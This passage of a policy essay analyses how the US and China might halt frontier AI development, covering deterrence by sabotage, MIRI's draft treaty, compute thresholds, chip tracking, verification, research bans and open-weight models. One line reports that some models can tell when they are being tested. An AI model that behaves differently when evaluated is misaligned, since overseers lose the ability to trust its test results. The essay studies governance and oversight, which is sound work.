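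China can call for cooperation more easily because it is behind the United States in AI. In July, Xi said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and urged others to take advantage of open-source AI. China would benefit if the United States slowed down and shared its methods. A verified joint pause would be less attractive to Beijing, since it would freeze the American lead and might expose China's data centers to American inspectors. China may refuse limits on AI while it is behind, as it has long refused to join limits on nuclear weapons while its arsenal is much smaller than America's. In 2024, it also suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan.

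The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Regular meetings make it easier to propose a pause, and an incident channel could help the countries respond to an accident together. But the INF Treaty and the test ban began with governments that had decided they wanted limits, and Washington and Beijing have not yet decided that.

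### Could threats do the work of a treaty?

If the countries can't agree to stop, each might still deter the other from racing ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments make clear they would sabotage any rival AI project that seemed likely to give the rival overwhelming power. Knowing this, neither country would try to gain such power. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. They thought that something like it already existed, because large AI projects are hard to protect from a determined state.

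Deterrence of this kind needs no treaty or invited inspectors. It could also solve a problem in Gan's model, where a leader won't restart its own program to punish cheating if the race is very dangerous. The leader might still be willing to disable the cheater's program, which would make the threat of punishment more believable without the added danger of a second project.

But the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in several places. Progress towards superintelligence is gradual and mostly hidden inside companies, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable, so a government might miss the moment to act or attack a harmless project. Sabotage might delay a project by only a few months, while nuclear retaliation would destroy a country. The targeted country might also retaliate with conventional weapons, so a policy meant to prevent a dangerous race could start a war.

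The balance might not last either. Gan cites Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who note that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary. A country whose AI became very good at defending computer networks might no longer fear sabotage, and that could happen just as its project became most dangerous. Threats also do not prevent an accident in a project that neither government considered worth attacking.

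The threat of sabotage makes inspection harder. Governments that expect an attack have good reason to scatter their data centers and keep the locations secret, but a verified pause requires them to declare where their chips are. If both countries keep the option of sabotage as insurance, each could use the other's declarations to choose targets, which gives both another reason to leave some sites undeclared.

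## What would an immediate halt require in practice?

Governments have to agree on what must stop before inspectors can check a halt. A rule against building superintelligence would be hard to apply, because nobody can measure a superintelligence before it exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability no inspector could safely test. The draft therefore also sets limits on training, and anyone who exceeds them without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence.

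### What could a ban measure?

Most proposals rely on counting the arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. A developer can estimate the total in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data, so a regulator can refuse permission before training starts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large training runs need conspicuous amounts of power and that governments can restrict who buys the chips.

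The EU's AI Act and the Sanders–Casar bill both use a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made American developers report very large training runs, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to Ansari, neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the figures companies report.

The number of FLOP used to train a model is a rough guide to its danger, because a better algorithm gets more capability out of the same amount of computation. The count must also include reinforcement learning, as it does in MIRI's draft, or it would miss a main source of progress.

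MIRI's team would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Capability tests therefore come after the training that a halt is meant to prevent, and some models can already tell when they are being tested. Rival countries must also be sure that the model they test is the one the other side actually uses, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Tests are more useful as a second safeguard. Under the draft, officials could test models trained within the limits and suspend a run that produced worrying abilities.

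A government could also forbid companies from using AI to build its successors. This would target the feedback loop directly, and Amodei's waiting period is a mild version of such a ban. But inspectors would have to find out what the models were working on, which is much harder than measuring how much computing a training run used. Even METR, with eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and data, could only roughly estimate how much AI had sped up the company's research.

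A halt that stopped only large training runs would now leave some very capable models helping to develop better algorithms. MIRI could treat this problem as less urgent when it published its draft in November 2025, because it thought that summer's models were not obviously capable of advancing AI research much by themselves. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the problem is now more pressing.

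The draft does ban such research, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) found that some of the 28 possible ways to check a research ban are not ready. Companies could at least instruct their models to refuse the work, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) reports no technical obstacle to writing that instruction. Confirming that a rival's models follow it would be harder.

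Barnett and colleagues also see no technical obstacle to setting compute thresholds, but think capability thresholds would need significant work. All three belong to the MIRI team that wrote the draft, but their preference for counting FLOP is understandable because it is the only one of these measures that lets officials refuse permission in advance.

### Which training runs would stop?

| Training | Rule in MIRI's draft |
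|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval beforehand, then monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

To get a training run approved, a developer would have to show officials the code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector on site would then both have to agree in writing. OpenAI would need the Chinese inspector's signature even for a run of 10^22 FLOP, one two-thousandth of the estimated 2×10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4. Officials could exempt specialized systems such as self-driving cars and medical tools.

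The ban would cover training runs much smaller than those at the frontier. GPT-4 used about 20 times the permitted training compute, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Anyone can download the weights of some of them, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so no government could recall those models. The draft would let people keep using existing models, including the one behind ChatGPT when the agreement began, but OpenAI could improve that model only slightly.

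MIRI's team chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because any progress in algorithms will let developers train more capable models with 10^24 FLOP. Other campaigners chose much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four plans. A "pause button" proposal that Koopmanschap helped write bans training above 10^25 FLOP. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* ban training above 10^27 and require licenses from 10^25. A limit of 10^27 would allow runs 50 times the size of GPT-4's, so it would slow the largest projects without stopping most of what developers do now.

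### How quickly could someone break the limit?

The draft measures groups of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. An H100 can do about 4×10^14 useful operations a second when it runs at 40% of its peak speed. With n chips, a run of F operations takes

F / (n × 4×10^14) seconds

The table applies this to the draft's two main thresholds. The last column gives the date by which MIRI's team expects governments to have found every cluster of that size.

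| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 | Time to reach 10^24 | Target date for finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 |

The draft requires any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be housed at a site that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Someone who owned exactly 16 could train a small model in less than three weeks, but would need five years to reach the amount of training compute that the draft bans. MIRI estimates 7.3 days and two years, because it assumes a faster number format and chips running at 50% of peak speed.

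The deadlines broadly depend on how quickly a cluster could finish a banned run. Governments would find a cluster of 1,000 chips before it could finish one that began on Day 1. The biggest sites could finish one within hours, so inspectors would need to be there when the agreement took effect. For the smallest clusters, one article of the draft gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate everything above 16 chips, but the timetable in an appendix allows two years. Two years is more plausible, since MIRI's team expects clusters below about 100 chips to be hard to find.

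### Finding the chips that already exist

Each country would begin by making owners declare their clusters. It would compare the declarations with sales records, electricity use and satellite images, and interview the technicians who build data centers. Whistleblowers could report hidden sites and claim asylum abroad. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they were, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a monitored building and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

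Sales records would show who owns many of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it, and the large data centers in Epoch's catalog hold only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. MIRI's team thinks smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

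Satellites can help find the largest data centers. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites of that size if nobody is hiding them. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. This estimate comes from a single open study that included very few small sites, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

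A hidden site with ten thousand chips could exceed MIRI's limit in three days. One such run would not be a disaster, since stronger models are already in use. Over a year, however, the site could perform about 1.3×10^26 operations, six times as many as GPT-4's training took. Reaching 10^27 operations would take it about eight years. A lower limit therefore leaves a wider margin of safety but is much harder to enforce, and satellites alone would not be enough to enforce MIRI's limit.

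### Following new chips

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two Korean companies and an American one make the special memory that AI chips need. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data center. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

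Taiwan's status would complicate a treaty led by Beijing. MIRI's team points out that Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC. China's own chip industry is growing, so inspectors would also need access to factories there.

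The draft lets the governing countries limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit is optional, but based on Gan's model it could be essential, because growing chip stocks eventually cause the agreements he models to fail.

Barnett and colleagues outline a simpler plan that would stop all production of new AI chips. Rivals could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that a factory had closed, without learning anything about AI models. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years, so stopping production then would have restrained developers much more than stopping it now. The plan would not affect chips already in data centers.

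### Is a chip running a model or training one?

Inspectors at a declared site would have to distinguish running an existing model, which the draft allows, from training a new one. The two look different from outside the chips because large-scale training requires thousands of chips to repeatedly exchange huge sets of adjustments to the model's weights, while a model answering questions sends out little more than text.

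Scher and Thiergart's most promising method for preventing large training runs is to divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips. Connections within a group would stay fast, but those between groups would carry only enough data for text. The groups could still run models but could not efficiently train a large one together. Inspectors would need to see the cables and equipment but not the developer's code, which would partly answer the objection that inspections expose secrets.

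Inspectors could also track chip time. The operator would declare what each chip had done, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the work to check. They would then need to show that the unexplained time was too short for a banned run. If each chip performs 4×10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of them. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, one banned run would occupy the whole site for more than nine months, so inspectors could leave much more time unexplained.

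Automatic classifiers can already recognize training from power use and network traffic. Ansari cites one with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested such tools against operators trying to disguise training. Methods for training across many distant sites are also improving, which makes the size of any single site less informative. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from ordinary use than pre-training is, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, as it does in ordinary use.

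If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off. A shutdown is easy to check but expensive. A country with weak verification would have to choose between shutting down useful AI services and trusting its rival.

### Who decides, and what follows a breach?

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and both would have to agree to every decision. A technical body would do the daily work under a director-general, who could change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Countries that joined later would have little say over the rules but could buy AI chips, which members would normally refuse to sell to anyone outside the agreement.

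Any member could raise a suspicion about another, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the council could order an inspection with 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. But since the council decides by consensus, China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI's team modeled these inspections, lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop it. An AI agreement between two powers that distrust each other would need something closer to that rule.

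Either country could use the same veto to block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft partly makes up for this by letting members act alone. A country with credible evidence of a breach could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage the project, seize chips or bomb a data center. It would have to publish its reasons, stop once the threat had ended and accept a review by the council. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate.

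Such threats might deter a small country. They are less convincing between two nuclear powers, because neither is likely to keep a promise not to respond to an attack on its own territory. If one cheated, the other would probably restart its own program.

A member could leave with 12 months' notice but would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that has decided its supreme interests require withdrawal is unlikely to do that. MIRI's team acknowledges the problem and suggests that each country could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, but nobody has built such a switch.

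### Which methods are ready?

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they studied would need years of research and development. They were still hopeful, because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a building and count the chips don't need chips that report their own location.

| Method | How soon | Source of the estimate |
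|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centers, with cameras | At once, if governments allow access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Satellite images | Now, for sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Working out a chip's location from how fast it answers distant servers | Near term, with software | Ansari |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Needs only minor changes to existing technology | Scher and Thiergart |
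| Secure processors attached to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, then time to fit them | Scher and Thiergart |
| Counters inside chips that record operations | 18 months to four years, then about four more to spread | Ansari |
| Training that starts only when several governments approve it electronically | No prototype | Ansari |

If chip companies began work on built-in counters now, the counters would be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034. MIRI's team, which is somewhat more optimistic, expects suitable monitoring technology to take two to five years to develop, and thinks engineers could add it to existing chips in another one or two years if governments had already located those chips. Even the low end of that estimate, three years, would be too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. A halt that began soon would have to rely on inspectors, cameras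 and intelligence agencies instead.

The intrusive verification methods will therefore be ready before the discreet ones that would make an agreement easier to accept. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that this order is a serious obstacle. An American president might accept a sealed device that reports only whether a chip has broken the limit, but would find it much harder to accept Chinese inspectors in the data centers that American intelligence agencies use. For sensitive sites, the draft allows more automatic checks and less foreign access, but those checks are the least developed.

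Governments can practice verification before they have a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers ways to check that exported chips have stayed with their approved buyers. On-site inspections are already established, and video inspections are relatively established. A newer idea is to ask buyers at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, which they can do only if they still have them. Governments could later use the same checks to verify an agreement on AI development, and exporters have reasons to want them now.

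### What domestic laws would governments need?

The draft would commit governments to act, but each would still need the power to make its companies comply. No American law clearly allows the president to order a company to stop training a model. Amodei has asked Congress to create that power, which suggests he thinks a new law is necessary.

Existing US law provides some of the powers a halt would require. Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict sales of chips and the transfer of technical knowledge to foreigners. The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from industry, and President Biden used it to make developers report large training runs. Neither is an obvious basis for stopping an American company from training a model on its own chips in the United States.

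A president could declare an emergency and send officials into AI companies without authority from Congress. Harry Truman tried something similar in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed Congress's authority to do so. AI companies could cite that ruling to challenge the order.

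Congress would have to set the limit on training and the penalties for exceeding it. It would also need to make chip owners and sellers report what they hold, allow inspectors into private buildings, and provide for moving chips and compensating their owners. All of this has some precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays for it. MIRI's team also cites a 1998 law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States. That law lets international inspectors into private companies, with a warrant if the owner refuses.

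If that law is a guide, this could take years. The United States signed the convention in January 1993, ratified it in 1997 and passed the law in October 1998. But Congress can move quickly when it is frightened. It authorized the use of military force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Other governments would face different obstacles. The EU can order a company to withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model from the European market, but it can't stop the company from training another one in America. China makes companies register public chatbots before release and could probably stop its developers faster than the United States could, but it would still have to agree to let foreign inspectors verify the halt.

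### What could happen in days, months and years?

| Time | Practical work | Legal and diplomatic work |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Companies stop large runs and tell models to refuse AI research. Officials go to known large data centers to count chips. | Companies act voluntarily. Governments use existing emergency powers and declare a joint halt. |
| Months | Officials check sales records, register clusters down to about 100 chips, and install cameras and limits on data flow. | Legislatures pass laws on training, reporting, inspection and compensation. Governments agree on access for foreign inspectors. |
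| Years | Officials look for clusters down to 16 chips. Engineers build secure monitoring into chips. | Governments ratify a treaty, bring in other countries and adjust the limits. |

OpenAI's pauses suggest that a company can stop a training run almost at once, but for the first few days outsiders would mostly have to trust the company's claim that it had stopped. Switching off whole data centers would be much easier for officials to confirm, but customers would lose the AI services they already use. Barnett and colleagues think governments may end up with a plan of this kind if they act only after AI has done serious harm.

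Day 1 in MIRI's timetable is the day the agreement takes effect, which could be years after leaders decide they want one. By then, governments should know where the clusters above 1,000 chips are, and should have trained inspectors and prepared buildings to house the chips that have to move. If leaders decided on a halt tomorrow without this preparation, they would miss most of the early deadlines.

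For that reason, MIRI's team also describes a version that governments could introduce in stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, tell each other about their most consequential systems once a year, and give notice of very large training runs.
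3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways to check them.
4. The full agreement takes effect, and other countries join.
5. Researchers and governments work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world builds superintelligence once it has solved them.

The dialogue and incident channel between Washington and Beijing fit the first two stages. Neither government has said it will notify the other of its large training runs. Notifying each other would be a useful next step because it requires no inspectors and no limit on anyone's work, and each country could check the notices against its own intelligence from satellites and spies.

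## Could research be stopped as well, and how long would a halt hold?

MIRI's draft would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, but a run of that size would produce a better model each year as methods improved. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments would probably also need to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power it takes each year to reach the same capability. The main published estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

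The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), or roughly a threefold improvement a year. This estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models.

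The sixfold estimate comes from the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumed that a model's capability score, C, is

C = k × ln F + b

where F is the training compute, k reflects how much extra computing helps, and b reflects the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share data and methods and differ mainly in size. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the computing needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But k rests on only 12 models, and the results for the separate families ranged from no reduction at all to fiftyfold.

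The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). For each of several capability levels, Scher drew a line through the models that had each set a new low for the computing used to reach it. In data from 2023 to 2025, the computing needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Individual lines ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, which one critic took as a sign that the method was unreliable. Scher's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

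Scher's figures are higher partly because he measured catch-up, or how quickly later developers reproduce a capability someone else has already reached. Those developers know the capability is achievable and can train on the stronger model's output. His data also include gains from post-training, and tuning for benchmarks may have raised some recent models' scores. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author had worked on some of the earlier estimates, estimates about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

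Early in a halt, the speed at which smaller models catch up with larger ones may be the better guide to progress, because the strongest models would already exist and people could use them to train smaller ones. An early example of this technique, called distillation, is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Permitted models could therefore approach today's best quite quickly, but surpassing them would require new ideas, because distillation doesn't by itself take a small model beyond the one it learns from.

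### What happens to a fixed limit?

If the computing needed falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold reduction takes 1/log₁₀(g) years. The table assumes research continues at its present pace.

| Improvement per year | A 10^24 run matches today's 10^25 run after | A 10^22 run matches today's 10^24 run after | Chips needed in two years to do what 1,000 do today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 111 |
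| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 28 |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 1.7 years | 4 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | Less than 1 |

The third column matters because MIRI's draft requires no permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP. The last column shows how inspections would become less effective. If the compute needed for the same work fell 16-fold a year, work that now takes 1,000 chips would fit on four in two years, well below the 16 at which the draft requires monitoring.

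Governments could keep lowering the compute limit. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 to about 3×10^23 FLOP after one year to hold capability steady, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible. Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone delivered about two years' worth of average progress.

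These rates would probably fall during a halt even without a research ban, because the biggest improvements have mainly helped large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that over ten years, new methods may have made runs of 10^16 FLOP only about 20 times as efficient, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for the whole field. A cap on training would keep developers from using methods that help only at a larger scale. But the paper's experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's limit, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers under a lasting limit might turn to methods suited to small runs, as university laboratories already do.

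### Who would a research ban cover, and how would inspectors check it?

MIRI's draft divides restricted research into a banned class and a controlled class that could continue under monitoring. In his June 2026 study of how to verify such rules, Scher leaves open what belongs in each class. He considers three kinds of potential violators: governments with secret projects, established developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and academics or small groups acting on their beliefs. He thinks thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI.

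Twelve of Scher's 28 mechanisms apply to the established developers, who would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. AI tools would read their code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations, so that inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. Researchers in sensitive fields would register their plans before starting and submit their results before publishing. Auditors could work on site full time. Several employees from different divisions might also sign regular statements that no banned work was under way, much as American chief executives certify their companies' accounts.

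Inspectors at monitored data centers would check the code of permitted training runs for methods that nobody had used before the agreement. Scher rates this check highly because it could stop a secret project from applying its discoveries on the world's largest clusters. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvements. A sudden gain would justify an investigation, but current tests are too weak to prove a breach.

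Inspectors would interview the people most able to do banned research, and officials likely to know about it, asking what they had worked on since the ban began. Someone from the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent abuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff. Scher would also fund research into lie detection. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable, and he would use a suspicious result only to prompt further inquiry.

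Whistleblowers would get secure, anonymous reporting channels and a reward. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants and their families could be offered asylum. National leaders could publicly declare that secret AI research is a serious offense even if a superior orders it. If a tip seemed credible, an international judge accepted by the host country could approve a search.

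Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, which governments could start using right away, to be the most effective ways of detecting secret projects. He is uncertain how well verification would work overall, and considers undeclared data centers the hardest problem. Small experiments are also hard to detect. Around half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop, and he knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Larger experiments are easier to notice, and researchers need them because many ideas that work at a small scale fail at a large one.

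### How much time would a ban buy?

A ban could work without catching everyone, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls this speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced.

If progress varies with the square root of research effort, as Cotra assumed for labor, a fall in effort to 10% of its former level would slow progress to about 32% of its former speed, and a fall to 1% would slow it to 10%. The table shows how long it would take before a 10^24 run could match today's 10^25 run.

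| Improvement per year before the ban | No ban | Effort falls to 10% | Effort falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.6 years | 21 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 13 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 2.6 years | 8.3 years |

On these assumptions, even a leaky ban would turn a delay of months into one of years. The delay might be longer still, because a halt would also cut the computing available for experiments, and the square root accounts only for lost labor. It would be shorter if the most talented researchers were the ones who carried on, or if one of those who did made a breakthrough comparable to the transformer. A halt could also end for reasons other than research. In Gan's model, growing stocks of chips shrink the response window until the agreement fails, however well the research ban works.

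### Objections to restricting research

MIRI's team concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Scientists value the freedom to choose their own questions, and Scher warns that governments could misuse his mechanisms to suppress legitimate work or political opponents. The draft responds that a race to superintelligence could put far more power in the hands of a few people. That may be true, but it doesn't protect researchers from abusive inspectors, so the agreement itself would need to include safeguards.

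American law is a more specific obstacle, because it limits the government's power to block publication. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a court would let the government block publication of AI research only if it had hard evidence of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and nobody has yet shown that AI causes damage of that kind. A federal appeals court also ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

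Congress could probably defend a ban on certain experiments in court more easily than a ban on publishing ideas, because running a training program on a thousand chips is easier to treat as conduct than as speech. It could also attach conditions to research grants. But new theories would still spread under such a ban, and someone outside the agreement could test them.

Others object that nobody can cleanly separate safety research from capability research. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favors the ones they prefer. He meant it as a step towards safer AI, but OpenAI then used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Reviewers classifying that work in 2017 could easily have got it wrong. The draft's controlled class partly answers this objection, since safety researchers could keep working on existing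 models while inspectors watched for methods that made models more capable. Scher admits that it is hard to predict where research will lead. A cautious reviewer might therefore reject some of the safety work that a halt is supposed to make time for.

The same difficulty affects the rest of computing. A faster way to train neural networks helps both a hospital that reads X-rays and a company that wants superintelligence. MIRI's team hopes that the damage outside AI would be negligible but accepts that the ban might have to be fairly broad within AI. The number of people affected depends heavily on where governments draw the line. If they included every software engineer, the ban would affect tens of millions of people.

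AI systems that can do research pose the most serious problem. Inspectors can interview a few thousand people, but anyone with the chips can copy an AI researcher, and it has no colleagues who might report it. Scher notes that watching an AI closely does raise fewer legal and moral objections than watching a person. Data centers could scan what models were working on, or run only models from an approved list. An agreement could also make new models worse at AI research, for instance by capping code at 5% of their training data.

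Those rules would come too late for models that already write most of their developers' code. The guess that research effort would fall to 1–10% is also doubtful, because AI that made each remaining researcher ten times as productive would cancel out a fall to 10%. Anthropic's staff reported a slightly larger boost than that from their strongest internal model, although METR gave their answers little weight. A research ban would delay progress much longer if it began before AI could do most of the work.

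### What earlier moratoria achieved

Scientists have stopped dangerous research before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

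The moratorium held for seven months without inspectors. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them relied on public money, and the researchers had proposed the pause themselves and expected it to be short. The rules came under strain almost as soon as commercial interest arrived. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, one of several racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. AI developers resemble that team more than they resemble Berg's group.

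A government can pause some research by withholding money. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to people. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the NIH later allowed ten to continue. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a system for reviewing such proposals. Laboratories complied because they needed the grants, but the pause did not bind private or foreign funders. Officials also had to decide which experiments the pause covered, and critics still dispute the NIH's 2016 decision that it did not cover a project on bat coronaviruses. Frontier AI developers don't depend on federal grants, so the same method would have little effect on them.

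Human cloning is the longest-lasting example. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce a child. The United States never passed a federal ban, and the United Nations adopted only a nonbinding declaration in 2005. Even so, nobody has shown that a cloned child has been born, although Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. The halt has lasted largely because few people want to clone a child. Most attempts at cloning animals fail, the risk to a child would be severe, and a country with cloned citizens would gain no advantage over its rivals. Researchers who wanted cloned embryos as a source of stem cells soon had another way to make similar cells.

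Strong disapproval doesn't stop everyone. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, despite a broad scientific consensus against doing so. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and the work did not spread. A breach of a ban on AI research might be harder to contain, because others could copy a better training method or a stronger model as soon as it leaked.

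### Models that anyone can download

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines open-weight models as those whose parameters anyone can download, modify and train further. A halt could prevent new releases but could not recall models already released. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Barnett considers the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

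During a halt, everyone would still have access to AI at least as capable as the strongest open-weight model available when it began. A company can instruct its hosted model to refuse AI research, but it can't impose that instruction on copies of an open-weight model that other people run and modify.

MIRI's draft accepts this for existing models on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. But if a developer released a model that could automate AI research, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few.

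Keeping such a model private would help only up to a point. Developers make many copies during training, and according to Barnett, no one yet knows how to prove that all of them have been deleted. If OpenAI said it had erased a dangerous model, China could not confirm this and would have to keep the company under surveillance. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early and prevent developers from training such models.

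Restricting open weights also has drawbacks. Independent researchers use these models to study safety without a company's permission, and smaller countries use them to avoid depending on American or Chinese providers. A halt that left existing open models alone would preserve most of these benefits. Governments would still have to decide whether to restrict new releases during negotiations, because any model released before the agreement took effect would remain available throughout the halt.

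## What would a pause be for, and could it do harm?

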